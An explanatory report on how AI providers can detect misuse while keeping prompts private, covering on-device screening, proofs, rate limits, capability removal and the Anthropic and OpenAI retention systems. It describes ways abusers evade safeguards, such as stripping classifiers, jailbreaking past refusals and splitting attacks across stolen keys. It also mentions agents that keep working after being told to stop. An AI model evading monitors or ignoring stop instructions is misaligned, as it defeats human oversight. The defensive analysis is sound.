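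SealCall protects users from misbehaving agents, but it doesn't protect the provider against misuse by users. The user's controller makes the decision, so a user who wanted the agent to attack a network could ignore the result or remove the controller. The checking company wouldn't find out, because it can't read the verdict either.

A provider also couldn't speed up its own guardrail by having users turn their prompts into numbers first, unless it had proof that the user's device had computed the numbers from the actual prompt. Without that proof, an abuser could ask the model for help with a weapon and send the guardrail the numbers for a cake recipe.

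## What protection remains if nothing on the server screens the prompt?

A private service may run no safety classifier on its servers, because the provider has promised not to look at prompts or because screening encrypted text takes too much computation. The provider can still put a classifier on the user's device, rely on people to report abuse, limit how much each user can ask, and restrict what the model can do and who may use it.

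### Screening before encryption

The paralegal's software could run a safety classifier on her contract before encrypting it, and block anything the classifier flags. The software also decrypts the answer, so it could check the prompt and answer together before showing her the answer. Nobody outside her office would see the text or the classifier's results.

Screening in the official app would stop people who ask on impulse or don't know how to get around the app. It wouldn't stop anyone who can write a different app, as Dittmar and colleagues did for Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The provider receives ciphertext either way and can't tell whether a classifier has checked the text. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SECNEURON* that users can easily bypass or remove such filters on machines they control. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation for end-to-end encrypted messaging,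 many designs for screening entirely on the device aim only at "soft" moderation, which users can bypass if they wish. The app also gives attackers a copy of the classifier, so they can practice evading it without alerting the provider.

### Apple's plan to match photos

The best-known attempt at on-device screening was a system Apple announced in August 2021. iPhones in the United States would check photos being uploaded to iCloud for known child sexual abuse material. For each photo, the phone would compute a fingerprint that survives resizing and small edits, and compare it with fingerprints supplied by child safety organizations. The phone couldn't determine whether a photo matched, and Apple could open the matches only after an account had about 30 of them.

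Apple planned to enforce the threshold with secret sharing. With a threshold of two, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on that line. One point is compatible with every possible key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the line is replaced by a curve that takes 30 points to determine. Each matching photo would have given Apple one more usable share. With 30 shares, Apple could have recovered the key and decrypted small copies of the matching photos, which a person would have reviewed before Apple reported the account. Phones would also have sent dummy matches so that Apple couldn't tell how many real matches an account below the threshold had.

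The same design could apply to prompts, with one share for each prompt the classifier flags. But Apple was matching known pictures, and assumed that about one innocent photo in a million would match by accident. An account with 20,000 photos would then have 0.02 false matches on average. A text classifier that wrongly flags one prompt in 2,000 would average ten false flags in 20,000 prompts. If false flags are independent, such a user would have only about a one in four million chance of reaching the threshold of 30. A toxicologist whose ordinary work sets off the classifier once in 200 prompts would average 100 false flags, and would almost certainly pass the threshold.

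Within weeks of the announcement, researchers extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and made unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later said that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, much as its critics had argued.

In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) make the critics' case in the most detail. They argue that on-device scanning can fail and that people can evade or abuse it. They also reject the claim that running the scanner on the user's device is a security feature, because a scanner there can reach private notes and family photos that the owner never meant to send.

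Part of this criticism applies less to AI prompts, because the user has already chosen to send the text to a company's model. Scanners that report what they find are more dangerous than classifiers that can only refuse to send a prompt, which a government could use to censor people but not to find dissidents. But an update could add reporting later, so users would still need a way to check which version they have.

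### Proving that a prompt passed

A zero-knowledge proof could stop a modified app from skipping the classifier. Let *x* be the prompt, *r* the random number used to encrypt it, and *C* a classifier that both sides have agreed on. The user's software sends the ciphertext *c* with a proof of this statement:

"I know an *x* and an *r* such that *c* = Enc(*x*, *r*) and *C*(*x*) = harmless."

The provider checks the proof and discards any request without a valid one. The abuser can no longer run the classifier on a cake recipe while asking the model about a weapon, because the same *x* appears in both parts of the statement.

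If the model runs in an enclave, running the classifier there too is simpler. Proofs are more useful with homomorphic encryption (HE), where the provider could reject a flagged prompt before spending hours of GPU time on it.

Most research on proofs for language models has the opposite aim, to let a provider prove to users that it ran the promised model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. The speed of Anthropic's system, FlashProve, gives an idea of how long a proof of classification might take. Speeds for other systems appear in Solberg's *Sable* (2026); Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026); *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training; and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured an older system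 called zkLLM.

| Reported by | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Solberg, on the system zkGPT | GPT-2, on an ordinary processor | About 22 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 512 tokens through models of just over 1 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, on zkLLM | One run of Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds |
| Solberg | 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, on one GPU | 92.5 seconds |
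| Solberg, on FlashProve | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens through Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters), on one H100 | About 220 seconds |
| Song | Random checks on an answer from Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time |

(The FlashProve time follows from its reported speed of about 111 tokens per second.)

Proving the verdict of a billion-parameter safety classifier on a short prompt would therefore take somewhat under a minute. That is too slow for ordinary chat, but it adds little to the 17 hours that a 200-token answer takes under homomorphic encryption.

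Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Whoever computes the proof has to see the prompt, so the paralegal can't run the job on a rented server without exposing her contract. Sable's 92.5-second proof needed 37 GiB of GPU memory and 101 GiB of main memory, which no phone and few laptops have. A smaller classifier would need less. zkGPT's 22 seconds are encouraging, since GPT-2 is about the size of the small models developers often use for classification.

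Existing systems would also need changes before users could rely on them in this role. Sable is fast partly because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal some values from inside the computation. That is acceptable when the person checking the proof already knows the prompt, but a provider might use those values to learn something about the contract. FlashProve-Next hides the secret data and works with a model's normal arithmetic, but it checks only random samples of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could get almost half of the work wrong and still pass. That is enough to catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model, but an abuser needs to falsify only the last step, where the classifier's score becomes "harmless".

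Sable covers every step, which requires a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's converted Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Developers would have to convert a safety classifier the same way and then measure its errors again.

Even a perfect proof covers only what *C* can recognize. The proof also can't cover the model's answer, which doesn't exist yet when the user sends the prompt. The next prompt could come with a proof about the whole conversation so far, including the last answer, but an abuser could still get one harmful answer before having to start a new conversation.

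### Reports from the other person in the chat

Encrypted messaging services can't read messages either, and they rely heavily on recipients to report abuse. If someone reports a threat, their app can send the readable message to the company, but the company then has to verify that the reporter didn't make it up.

Facebook introduced a solution called message franking for its encrypted chats in 2016. In simplified form, it works like this:

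1. The sender's app picks a random key *k* and computes a tag, *t* = Hash(*k*, *m*), from the message *m*. It encrypts *m* and *k* together for the recipient.
2. The company's server receives the ciphertext and *t*. Using a secret key of its own, it computes a stamp over *t*, the sender's account and the time, and passes everything on.
3. The recipient's app decrypts *m* and *k* and recomputes *t*. If the result doesn't match, the app rejects the message.
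4. To report the message, the recipient sends *m*, *k*, *t* and the stamp to the company, which recomputes the tag and the stamp.

The tag reveals nothing about the message to anyone without *k*, so messages that nobody reports stay private. The sender can't deny a reported message, because finding another message with the same tag is infeasible. The recipient can't invent a message, because only the company can make the stamp.

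All of this depends on a recipient who objects to the message. When someone asks an AI model how to culture a pathogen, the model is the only recipient, and only the person who wanted the answer sees it. The provider could train the model to report such requests, but that would amount to a safety classifier on the server, and a jailbreak that overcame the model's refusal would probably prevent the report too.

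Franking could still be useful when the user objects to the model's answer. If a private chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, that person or their family could report the answer, and a stamp from the enclave would prove that the model had written it.

Reports could also come from people outside the chat who receive what the model writes. The Chinese dating apps that Anthropic described had at least 25,000 people on the other side of the conversations, and some presumably noticed that something was wrong, but they could complain only to the studio that was deceiving them. A stamp from the model's provider on every message would have let them complain to the provider instead, but the studio controlled the apps and would have removed the stamps.

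### Limits for users without names

A provider can limit anonymous users' requests without learning which ones come from the same person. Apple's tokens partly achieve this, but cryptographers have designed stricter systems in which each user registers once and receives a signed secret *s* that the provider never sees.

Suppose that the limit is 50 requests a day. For request number *i*, the user's software computes

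token = *F*(*s*, date, *i*),

where *F* is a function whose results look random to anyone without *s*. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that *s* belongs to a registered user and that *i* lies between 1 and 50. The provider can't link the 50 tokens to one another. For a 51st request, the user would have to use some *i* again, which would produce a token the provider has already seen that day, and the provider would refuse it.

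Anonymous blocklists rest on the same idea. Each request carries a ticket made of a random number *n* and the value *F*(*s*, *n*). When a request turns out to be abusive, the provider puts its ticket on a public list. Before each later request, a user must prove in zero knowledge that their secret doesn't produce any of the listed values:

*F*(*s*, *n*ⱼ) ≠ *v*ⱼ for every ticket (*n*ⱼ, *v*ⱼ) on the list.

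Honest users can prove this, but the abuser can't, because their secret does produce one of the values. The abuser loses access without anyone finding out who they are or which other requests they sent. A provider can also allow a few violations before blocking someone, by having users prove that fewer than three of the listed tickets are theirs. The work grows with the list: in the basic design, a user has to prove 10,000 inequalities for a list of 10,000 tickets. Later designs save work by reusing the proofs for older tickets.

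Someone has to decide that a request was abusive. Editors can do this easily on a public wiki because they can see the vandalism, but on a private AI service with no screening, there is a problem with relying on any of the parties who could decide.

| Who could issue the strike | What they would need | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The text or a verdict | Receives neither |
| User's own app | A classifier on the device | An abuser can remove it |
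| Customer's security team | Readable copies of the staff's prompts | The customer may be the abuser |
| Victim outside the chat | The ticket of the request that caused the harm | Rarely has it |

Without a classifier on the server, the blocklist would therefore stay nearly empty. A classifier in an enclave could fill it by releasing only the tickets of requests it flags as serious violations. A provider like Apple could then bar repeat abusers while keeping everyone's requests unlinkable.

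Rate limits need no judgment about content, so they work even when nobody can read anything. As at Apple, though, they do little against a patient person with a few questions. In the tests by Alfano and colleagues, 8.27% of an automated attacker's attempts succeeded when the model had only its own training to rely on. With a limit of 20 prompts a day, and if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success on the first day is

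1 − 0.9173^20 ≈ 82%.

Someone who needs 30 such answers would take about 18 days. Strict limits are better at making large operations expensive. The accounts in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged fewer than 900 exchanges a day, so a limit of about 1,000, like the one Dittmar and colleagues found at Apple, would hardly have affected it. With a limit of 50, the operators would have needed about 60,000 accounts on their busiest days instead of 3,500. Whether they could have gotten that many depends on how hard it is to register, and stopping people from registering twice probably requires checking an identity document or a payment card.

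### What the model refuses and what it never learned

Companies train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and the refusals work just as well inside an enclave or under encryption. They stop people who ask directly, but jailbreaks get around them, and some models hardly refuse at all. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

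A developer can also try to keep the dangerous skill out of the model, so that a successful jailbreak gives an attacker less help. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises but tried to keep general coding skills. The released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that data left in.

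The cuts lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate but left most of its hacking ability intact. K3 scored 33.3% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the extra training since K3 had added about 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than ten. Finding flaws in software requires much of the same knowledge as writing it, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Removal might work better for skills that depend on a narrow body of facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. But a user could paste some of the missing facts into the prompt, and anyone with the weights can train the model further.

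Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than making the model safe. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model that anyone could already download, scored 85.7%. K3.1 Pro scored lower than that with the cuts and would have scored higher without them, but an attacker can still use DeepSeek's model instead.

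AsiaOne notes that developers of open-weight models lose much of their ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the files are widely available. The provider of a hosted private service can't monitor the prompts, but it can still replace the model or cut off a customer.

### Locked skills and vetted customers

Removing a skill from a model takes it away from everyone, including the security testers who need it. Wang, Du and colleagues propose restricting access to it instead. Their system, SecNeuron, identifies which neurons matter most for each type of task and encrypts each group under its own key. Everyone downloads the same encrypted model, but the developer's access rules determine which groups each customer can decrypt. A rule might give the medical skills only to a licensed hospital. Neurons that stay encrypted contain random-looking numbers that would disrupt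 the rest of the model, so the software detects and removes them.

In the experiments, accuracy on locked tasks fell below 25%, while accuracy on permitted tasks dropped by no more than 2%. Locking programming reduced the model's accuracy at writing malicious code from 59% to 15%. The developer can change a customer's permissions just by sending a new key.

SecNeuron restricts broad tasks without distinguishing good purposes from bad ones. A hospital can do without programming, so locking it removes one way to misuse the model without affecting the hospital's work. But a software company needs programming, and unlocking it presumably also unlocks much of the ability to write malware. Customers who run the model on their own machines might also retrain it to recover a locked skill. In a hosted service, customers never have the weights, so the provider could keep a locked version for most customers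 and an unlocked one for a few, without reading anyone's prompts.

The provider then has to choose those few. It can check a customer's identity, institution and intended use before the first prompt. This works with any form of encryption, and Anthropic already vets customers who want exemptions from its biology classifiers. Individual users can remain anonymous after vetting. A provider could sign a credential that marks its holder as an approved biologist, and the holder could later prove in zero knowledge that they have such a credential, without revealing which one.

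Vetting keeps out people who can't show a plausible reason for access, including some honest ones, such as independent researchers without an institution. It misses anyone who gets in through an approved customer, as the extortionists with a victim's access key did, or through a reseller such as the covert platform for life scientists. A provider can repeat its checks every year, but if it can't read prompts, it will learn of a stolen key or a reseller only when traffic jumps or somebody complains.

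## How can misuse spread over many requests be found if the provider keeps nothing?

A safety classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking steps. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how to find such misuse among customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic at first insisted on keeping the text, but by late November both companies offered much the same arrangement, in which the customer stores the text and the provider's software reads it there.

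### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. A business could keep ZDR in workspaces that used older models, but it had to turn on retention in any workspace that used the new ones. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud platform, the text stayed with the cloud company.

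Anthropic argued that some attacks, including espionage by governments and extortion with stolen data, become visible only when its classifiers can analyze many requests together. Counting verdicts wouldn't help much with these, because a spy might ask Claude to translate some documents, sort a list of email addresses and write a login page without ever sending a request that a classifier would flag.

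Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later added stolen credentials as a reason for examining requests together. A thief's requests arrive under a trusted customer's name, so software can pick them out only by comparing them with what that customer normally sends.

Only a few approved reviewers at Anthropic can open a stored conversation, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive a log of access to their data. The June version of Anthropic's policy, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, links to a white paper on the threats to the retained text and the controls that protect it. But customers still had to trust Anthropic to enforce those controls.

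A 30-day window works better against fast attacks than slow ones. Anthropic assumed in its 2025 safeguards report that someone making a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If that person spread 36 queries evenly over six months, any 30-day window would contain only about six of them.

Customers mostly objected to who would hold the text and who might read it. Anthropic reports that businesses generally saw the security value of retention, but many, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use under the rule. If another company stored their sensitive data, they had to notify their own clients and change contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. If the paralegal's firm used Fable 5, a reviewer at Anthropic might open her client's contract because of a classifier's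 mistake. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the company's later retreat to this pushback.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19. It said, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content, which many organizations couldn't accept.

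Like Anthropic, OpenAI says it needs some context over time to detect risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. OpenAI also wants to catch AI agents that exceed their authority, such as one that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

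The consultancy Convective summarizes OpenAI's implementation guide in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. If the paralegal's firm used PSP with its own storage, her request would go through roughly these steps:

1. OpenAI's model answers the request, and a safety classifier checks the exchange.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule happens to select it, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and the answer.
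3. The software writes this record to the firm's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. The firm must not set its storage to delete records sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges.
6. If they find one, the firm receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only a category and a severity.

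If the firm uses its own keys, OpenAI's software also has to go through the firm's key service to read the record. If an intruder took over the firm's storage and deleted records to hide an attack, OpenAI's index would presumably show they were missing.

The second step could leave a large gap. Requests that look harmless are the ones a classifier is least likely to refer, so the system may depend on sampling to record them. Suppose that it samples 1% of requests and that an attack takes 20 requests, none of which the classifier refers. The chance that the system records at least two of them, the minimum for seeing any connection, is

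1 − 0.99^20 − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 ≈ 1.7%.

Even a 1% sample of messages would contain plenty of evidence of very large operations. Anthropic found dating apps that had handled about 2.36 million messages, and such a sample would include about 23,600 of them.

A classifier that refers mildly suspicious requests would detect small attacks much more reliably. If each of the 20 steps had a 30% chance of referral, the system would record at least two of them more than 99% of the time. It would also store many more innocent exchanges. OpenAI's August announcement gives neither the sampling rate nor the referral threshold, so it is hard to tell where its system falls between these cases.

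With PSP, OpenAI retains nothing, but the firm holds up to 30 days of encrypted exchanges that plain ZDR would have deleted. Convective points out that the firm's own retention policy has to cover them. The other side in a lawsuit might also ask for them.

In another version, which OpenAI calls Private Retention with Private Safety Processing (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI stores the text itself. This version applies when OpenAI withdraws ZDR for a particular model and customer. OpenAI then keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. Only three of the API's many endpoints (the addresses that receive different kinds of requests) support this version. It doesn't cover image generation or live voice conversations, for example.

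### Anthropic moves the text

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, together with Fable 5.1. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of an industry group for large banks and other critical companies worked on the design. According to the group's president, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

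With EFS, the customer can store prompts and answers in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

Customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so if a customer chooses only the first two, Anthropic's approved reviewers might still open flagged conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud company charges for storing the text and for every time software reads, writes or moves it.

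The Stack reports that Anthropic's customers store the text under their own retention policies, so they may have more control than OpenAI's customers over how long it is kept. If a firm could set its storage to delete everything after three days, Anthropic's rolling window would also shrink to three days.

EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends this offer to Fable 5.2, released in November, but only for a customer's internal business applications. Some products built on Claude have separate terms. Anthropic can withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse.

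For these customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the analysis of stored text that it had called necessary in June. It still had some record of their behavior, because it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention (ZDR). Vetted companies using the model internally are also less likely to be attackers than unknown customers. Still, Anthropic seems to have considered several months of weaker monitoring an acceptable risk for this group.

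### Where the two systems stood in December

OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on September 22, according to Convective. EFS followed in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on November 23, and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described it two days later as a public beta. Customers can use EFS through Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow.

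When EFS detects a threat, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect the case from the customer's own storage or through an API and add it to its existing software for tracking security alerts. The API suggests that Anthropic's systems hold some version of the case, at least briefly, but the public descriptions don't cover how much the company keeps or how it may use what it keeps.

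| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | PSP with ZDR | EFS with all its options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google | Customer's storage, for referred and sampled exchanges | Customer's storage |
| Who holds the keys | Provider; eligible customers can add their own | Customer, if it turns on its own keys | Customer |
| Whose software reads the text | Anthropic's | OpenAI's | Anthropic's, or the cloud company's on Bedrock and Google |
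| What the provider learns | Flags, and the text if a reviewer opens it | Category and severity | Results of real-time classifiers; unclear for flags across requests |
| Who reviews flags | Approved Anthropic staff | Customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer |
| Who pays for storage | No separate charge mentioned | Customer, through its cloud bill | Customer, through its cloud bill |

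OpenAI uses its signal to decide whether to act against an account, whereas Anthropic emphasizes that flags go to the customer. A customer that ignored its flags would therefore probably face consequences sooner at OpenAI, which matters most when the customer is suspected of the misuse.

Neither company's announcement reports how many attacks its system detects or how often it raises false alarms.

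### Contracts or enclaves?

Neither announcement mentions enclaves or attestation. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now cites an appendix of that paper, but as of early December 2026 no copy seemed to be publicly available. Tetali's talk on enclaves and safety guardrails presented the subject as still being explored and did not describe PSP.

Judging by the public evidence, both systems therefore rely on contracts, access controls and the encryption of stored copies. The provider's ordinary software still reads each prompt when the request arrives, as it does under plain ZDR. Moving the stored copy to the customer's cloud account protects the text only after the software has read it.

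Customer-managed keys let the customer check on the provider's monitoring, because the customer's key service can record each time the provider's software requests a key to open stored text. If the software normally requested 200 keys a day and one night requested 5,000, the paralegal's firm would have reason to call its provider or withdraw the key. The log may undercount how often text is opened if the software keeps keys in memory for a while, as OpenAI's does.

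The key log doesn't show what the software looks for once it has the text. An enclave with a published program would address this, and the jointly signed plans described earlier would go further by fixing the questions in advance. Either could work with text in the customer's storage, but only if the provider ran the monitor in an attested enclave and the customer's key service released keys only to that enclave.

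For now, a bank that accepts EFS trusts Anthropic's software with its text but wants to keep Anthropic's staff from reading it. Banks already make similar decisions about many suppliers. A user who worries that the provider itself might be dishonest gains much less from EFS.

### What a detector has to remember

Both companies assume that software must remember something to detect misuse over time. Sanchit Vir Gogia, the analyst quoted by CBINEWS, makes the same point, and says the dispute is about how much raw content a provider needs in addition to the signals it keeps.

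The assumption is correct, but "something" can be very small. A detector without memory computes its result from the current request *x* alone. If two accounts send the same request today, it must treat them alike, whatever they sent last week. A detector with memory keeps a state *s* for each account and updates it with every request:

new *s* = *g*(old *s*, *x*).

The detector then bases its verdict on *s*. If *s* is the full text of every request, the detector can look for anything. A count of flags takes up a few bits but can reveal only repeated flags.

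The provider doesn't always have to hold *s*. Because chat software resends the conversation with each message, a classifier can find misuse spread over one conversation without stored state. The same idea could work across conversations. An enclave could write notes about an account, encrypt them and hand them to the user's software, which would have to return them with the next request. An abuser might return an older, cleaner set of notes, so the provider would need to store a number for each account that shows which set is the latest. An abuser could still get a blank set by opening a new account.

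### Text, verdicts and fingerprints

Stored text lets a provider search old requests for abuse it didn't know to look for when they arrived. If researchers report a new jailbreak on the 20th of the month, the provider can search the previous 20 days for people who used it. No other kind of memory does this as well, because the others keep only what seemed important when the request arrived. Stored text also exposes the most if someone steals it or a court demands it.

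Stored verdicts expose much less, and providers already keep them. Besides blocked requests, a classifier can record weak signs that don't justify blocking anything. Suppose that it labels every request that involves scanning a computer network, and that the label applies to 5% of requests from ordinary accounts and 20% of requests from attackers. Each labeled request then multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each unlabeled one multiplies them by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. If 10 of an account's 50 requests carry the label, the odds rise by a factor of

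4^10 × (0.80/0.95)^40 ≈ 1,085.

If one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker to begin with, the chance that this one does is now about one in ten.

That would be enough to justify a closer look but not a suspension, because a company that tests its clients' networks would produce the same labels every working day. The calculation also treats requests as independent, but people tend to send similar requests in bunches, so the true odds would rise more slowly. A month of weak labels also reveals more about a customer than an occasional verdict does. The labels on a law firm's account, for example, might show that it had begun working on a takeover.

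Embeddings keep more information than verdicts but less than the full text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A provider that stored only embeddings could notice that 40 accounts had asked nearly the same question in different words, even if no classifier had flagged any of them. It could also embed a newly reported jailbreak and look for old requests with similar embeddings, which partly makes up for the missing text.

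But embeddings can reveal the text they were made from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word from their embeddings. A common embedding format uses 1,536 numbers of four bytes each, about 6 kilobytes, which is more than a typical one-paragraph prompt takes up as plain text. A provider that keeps embeddings for 30 days should probably protect them as carefully as prompts. Adding noise or storing fewer numbers would make reconstruction harder, but would also make similar requests harder to match.

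### Notes that only an enclave can read

If the classifier runs in an enclave, the enclave can keep records on each account between requests. It encrypts them with a key that only the same program can obtain and stores the ciphertext on the provider's ordinary disks, a technique called sealing. When the account sends another request, the enclave loads the records, updates them and seals them again. The provider sees only what the enclave's output rules allow, such as a verdict.

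The notes could contain almost anything, including short summaries of what a user has been doing. Anthropic's hierarchical summarization already works from summaries, though it runs on ordinary servers. An enclave could record on Monday that a user asked for a list of a hospital's public servers, then on Thursday link that note to a request for a login page in the hospital's style as part of the same plan. A 500-word summary takes about 3 kilobytes, so notes on a million accounts would take about 3 gigabytes.

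An updated program has a new fingerprint, so it can't open the old program's notes. The provider could start with blank notes after every update, but each improvement to the classifier would then help attackers by erasing the record of their earlier requests. It could instead let the old enclave pass its key to the new one. Someone would have to approve the new version first, because a malicious version could publish all the old notes.

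The machine's operator can also give the enclave an old copy of the notes, erasing the most recent flags. A provider that wants monitoring has little reason to do this, but a customer that runs the enclave on its own premises might. The enclave can recognize an old copy by checking it against a counter that only goes up and that the operator can't reset. As with any archive that depends on an enclave's key, one successful attack on the hardware could expose the notes on every account.

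### Patterns without people

Some analysis doesn't need to follow individual accounts. Clio, a system that Anthropic introduced in December 2024, shows its staff what people use Claude for without showing them the conversations. It works in several steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the topic and the task.
2. The software turns these notes into embeddings and groups similar conversations.
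3. A language model writes a title and a summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details.
4. The software discards groups that cover too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.
5. Staff browse the groups, which the software has arranged from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

Clio is good at finding coordinated misuse. In 2024, it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke the rules, even though no single conversation did.

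Clio discards small groups because they might identify someone, so it can miss a lone attacker with an unusual plan. To act against a suspicious group, staff also need to be able to trace its summary back to the accounts behind it, so Anthropic restricts that access to authorized people.

Clio doesn't get around ZDR either, because it has to read conversations to summarize them. Anthropic excluded customers with zero-retention agreements when it introduced Clio. A provider could summarize each request while answering it and keep only the summaries, or run the whole process in an enclave, as Google does with its private statistics on AI use. In both cases it would still store a description of what each customer did, at least until the next round of grouping.

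| What the system remembers | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Almost any pattern, including newly discovered ones | Attacks longer than the storage period | Everything |
| Verdicts | Repeated blocked attempts | Attacks made up of harmless steps | Which accounts set off the classifier |
| Weak labels | Accounts whose mix of requests is unusual | Attackers who resemble professionals | A rough profile of each customer's work |
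| Embeddings | Near-copies across many accounts | Steps that don't resemble one another | Possibly much of the text |
| Sealed notes in an enclave | Plans that develop over time | Details the notes left out | Nothing, unless the enclave fails |
| Summaries of large groups | Coordinated campaigns | Lone attackers | General trends |

### One attacker, several customers

When each customer stores its own text, a monitor can compare that customer's requests across days and employees, but comparing requests from different customers is much harder.

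Suppose a criminal steals access keys from a bank, a hospital and a law firm. The criminal uses the bank's key to ask for help listing a target company's servers, the hospital's key to request a program that tests the servers for a known flaw, and the law firm's key to request a polite email asking the target's staff to reset their passwords. Each customer's storage contains one piece of the attack. The bank's security team might see a strange request, but nobody there can connect it with the email.

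An attacker can also stay below a threshold by spreading flagged requests across several customers, just as with multiple accounts. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert from every customer, so it could add up the alerts, but it would need some reason to think they came from the same person. Timing alone wouldn't be enough, because if 1,000 customers each produced two cyberattack alerts a month, almost three would arrive every hour on average.

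The provider still has connection records, so it could notice that the keys of three unrelated customers had been used from one network address, but a careful thief would use three addresses. Under Anthropic's original 30-day rule, the company held the text of every customer that bought from it directly, so it could in principle have searched all of that text for the target's name.

The provider's software could technically still make these comparisons with EFS or PSP, because each customer lets it read that customer's records. But the public descriptions don't mention doing so, and many customers would probably object. Providers have also promised to keep customers' data apart. For example, OpenAI says in its Slack app directory entry that by default it never combines enterprise data across customers.

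A provider could compare fingerprints of suspicious details without combining the text. Whenever a monitor flagged a record, it would extract details such as the web address *d* of a target and compute

*h* = *F*(*k*, *d*),

where *F* is a random-looking function like the one behind anonymous rate limits, and *k* is its secret key. Each customer's monitor would send only *h* to the provider. If the bank, the hospital and the law firm all produced the same value, the provider would know that the three flagged records mentioned the same address.

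However, a provider that held *k* could compute the value for any address, including that of a company it suspected the law firm's client wanted to buy. It would be safer to keep *k* in an enclave that reported a match only when several customers had produced the same value. Even then, the method would find only attacks in which at least two pieces looked suspicious enough to flag. Common addresses would also match constantly, so the monitor would need a list of popular websites to ignore.

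The gap's importance depends on who can use these arrangements. Both companies limit them to eligible organizations, so an unknown attacker would need a stolen key, a job at one of those organizations, or a reseller such as the covert platform for life scientists. Providers still keep the text of most other customers, including text from the kind of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found in the Alibaba campaign.

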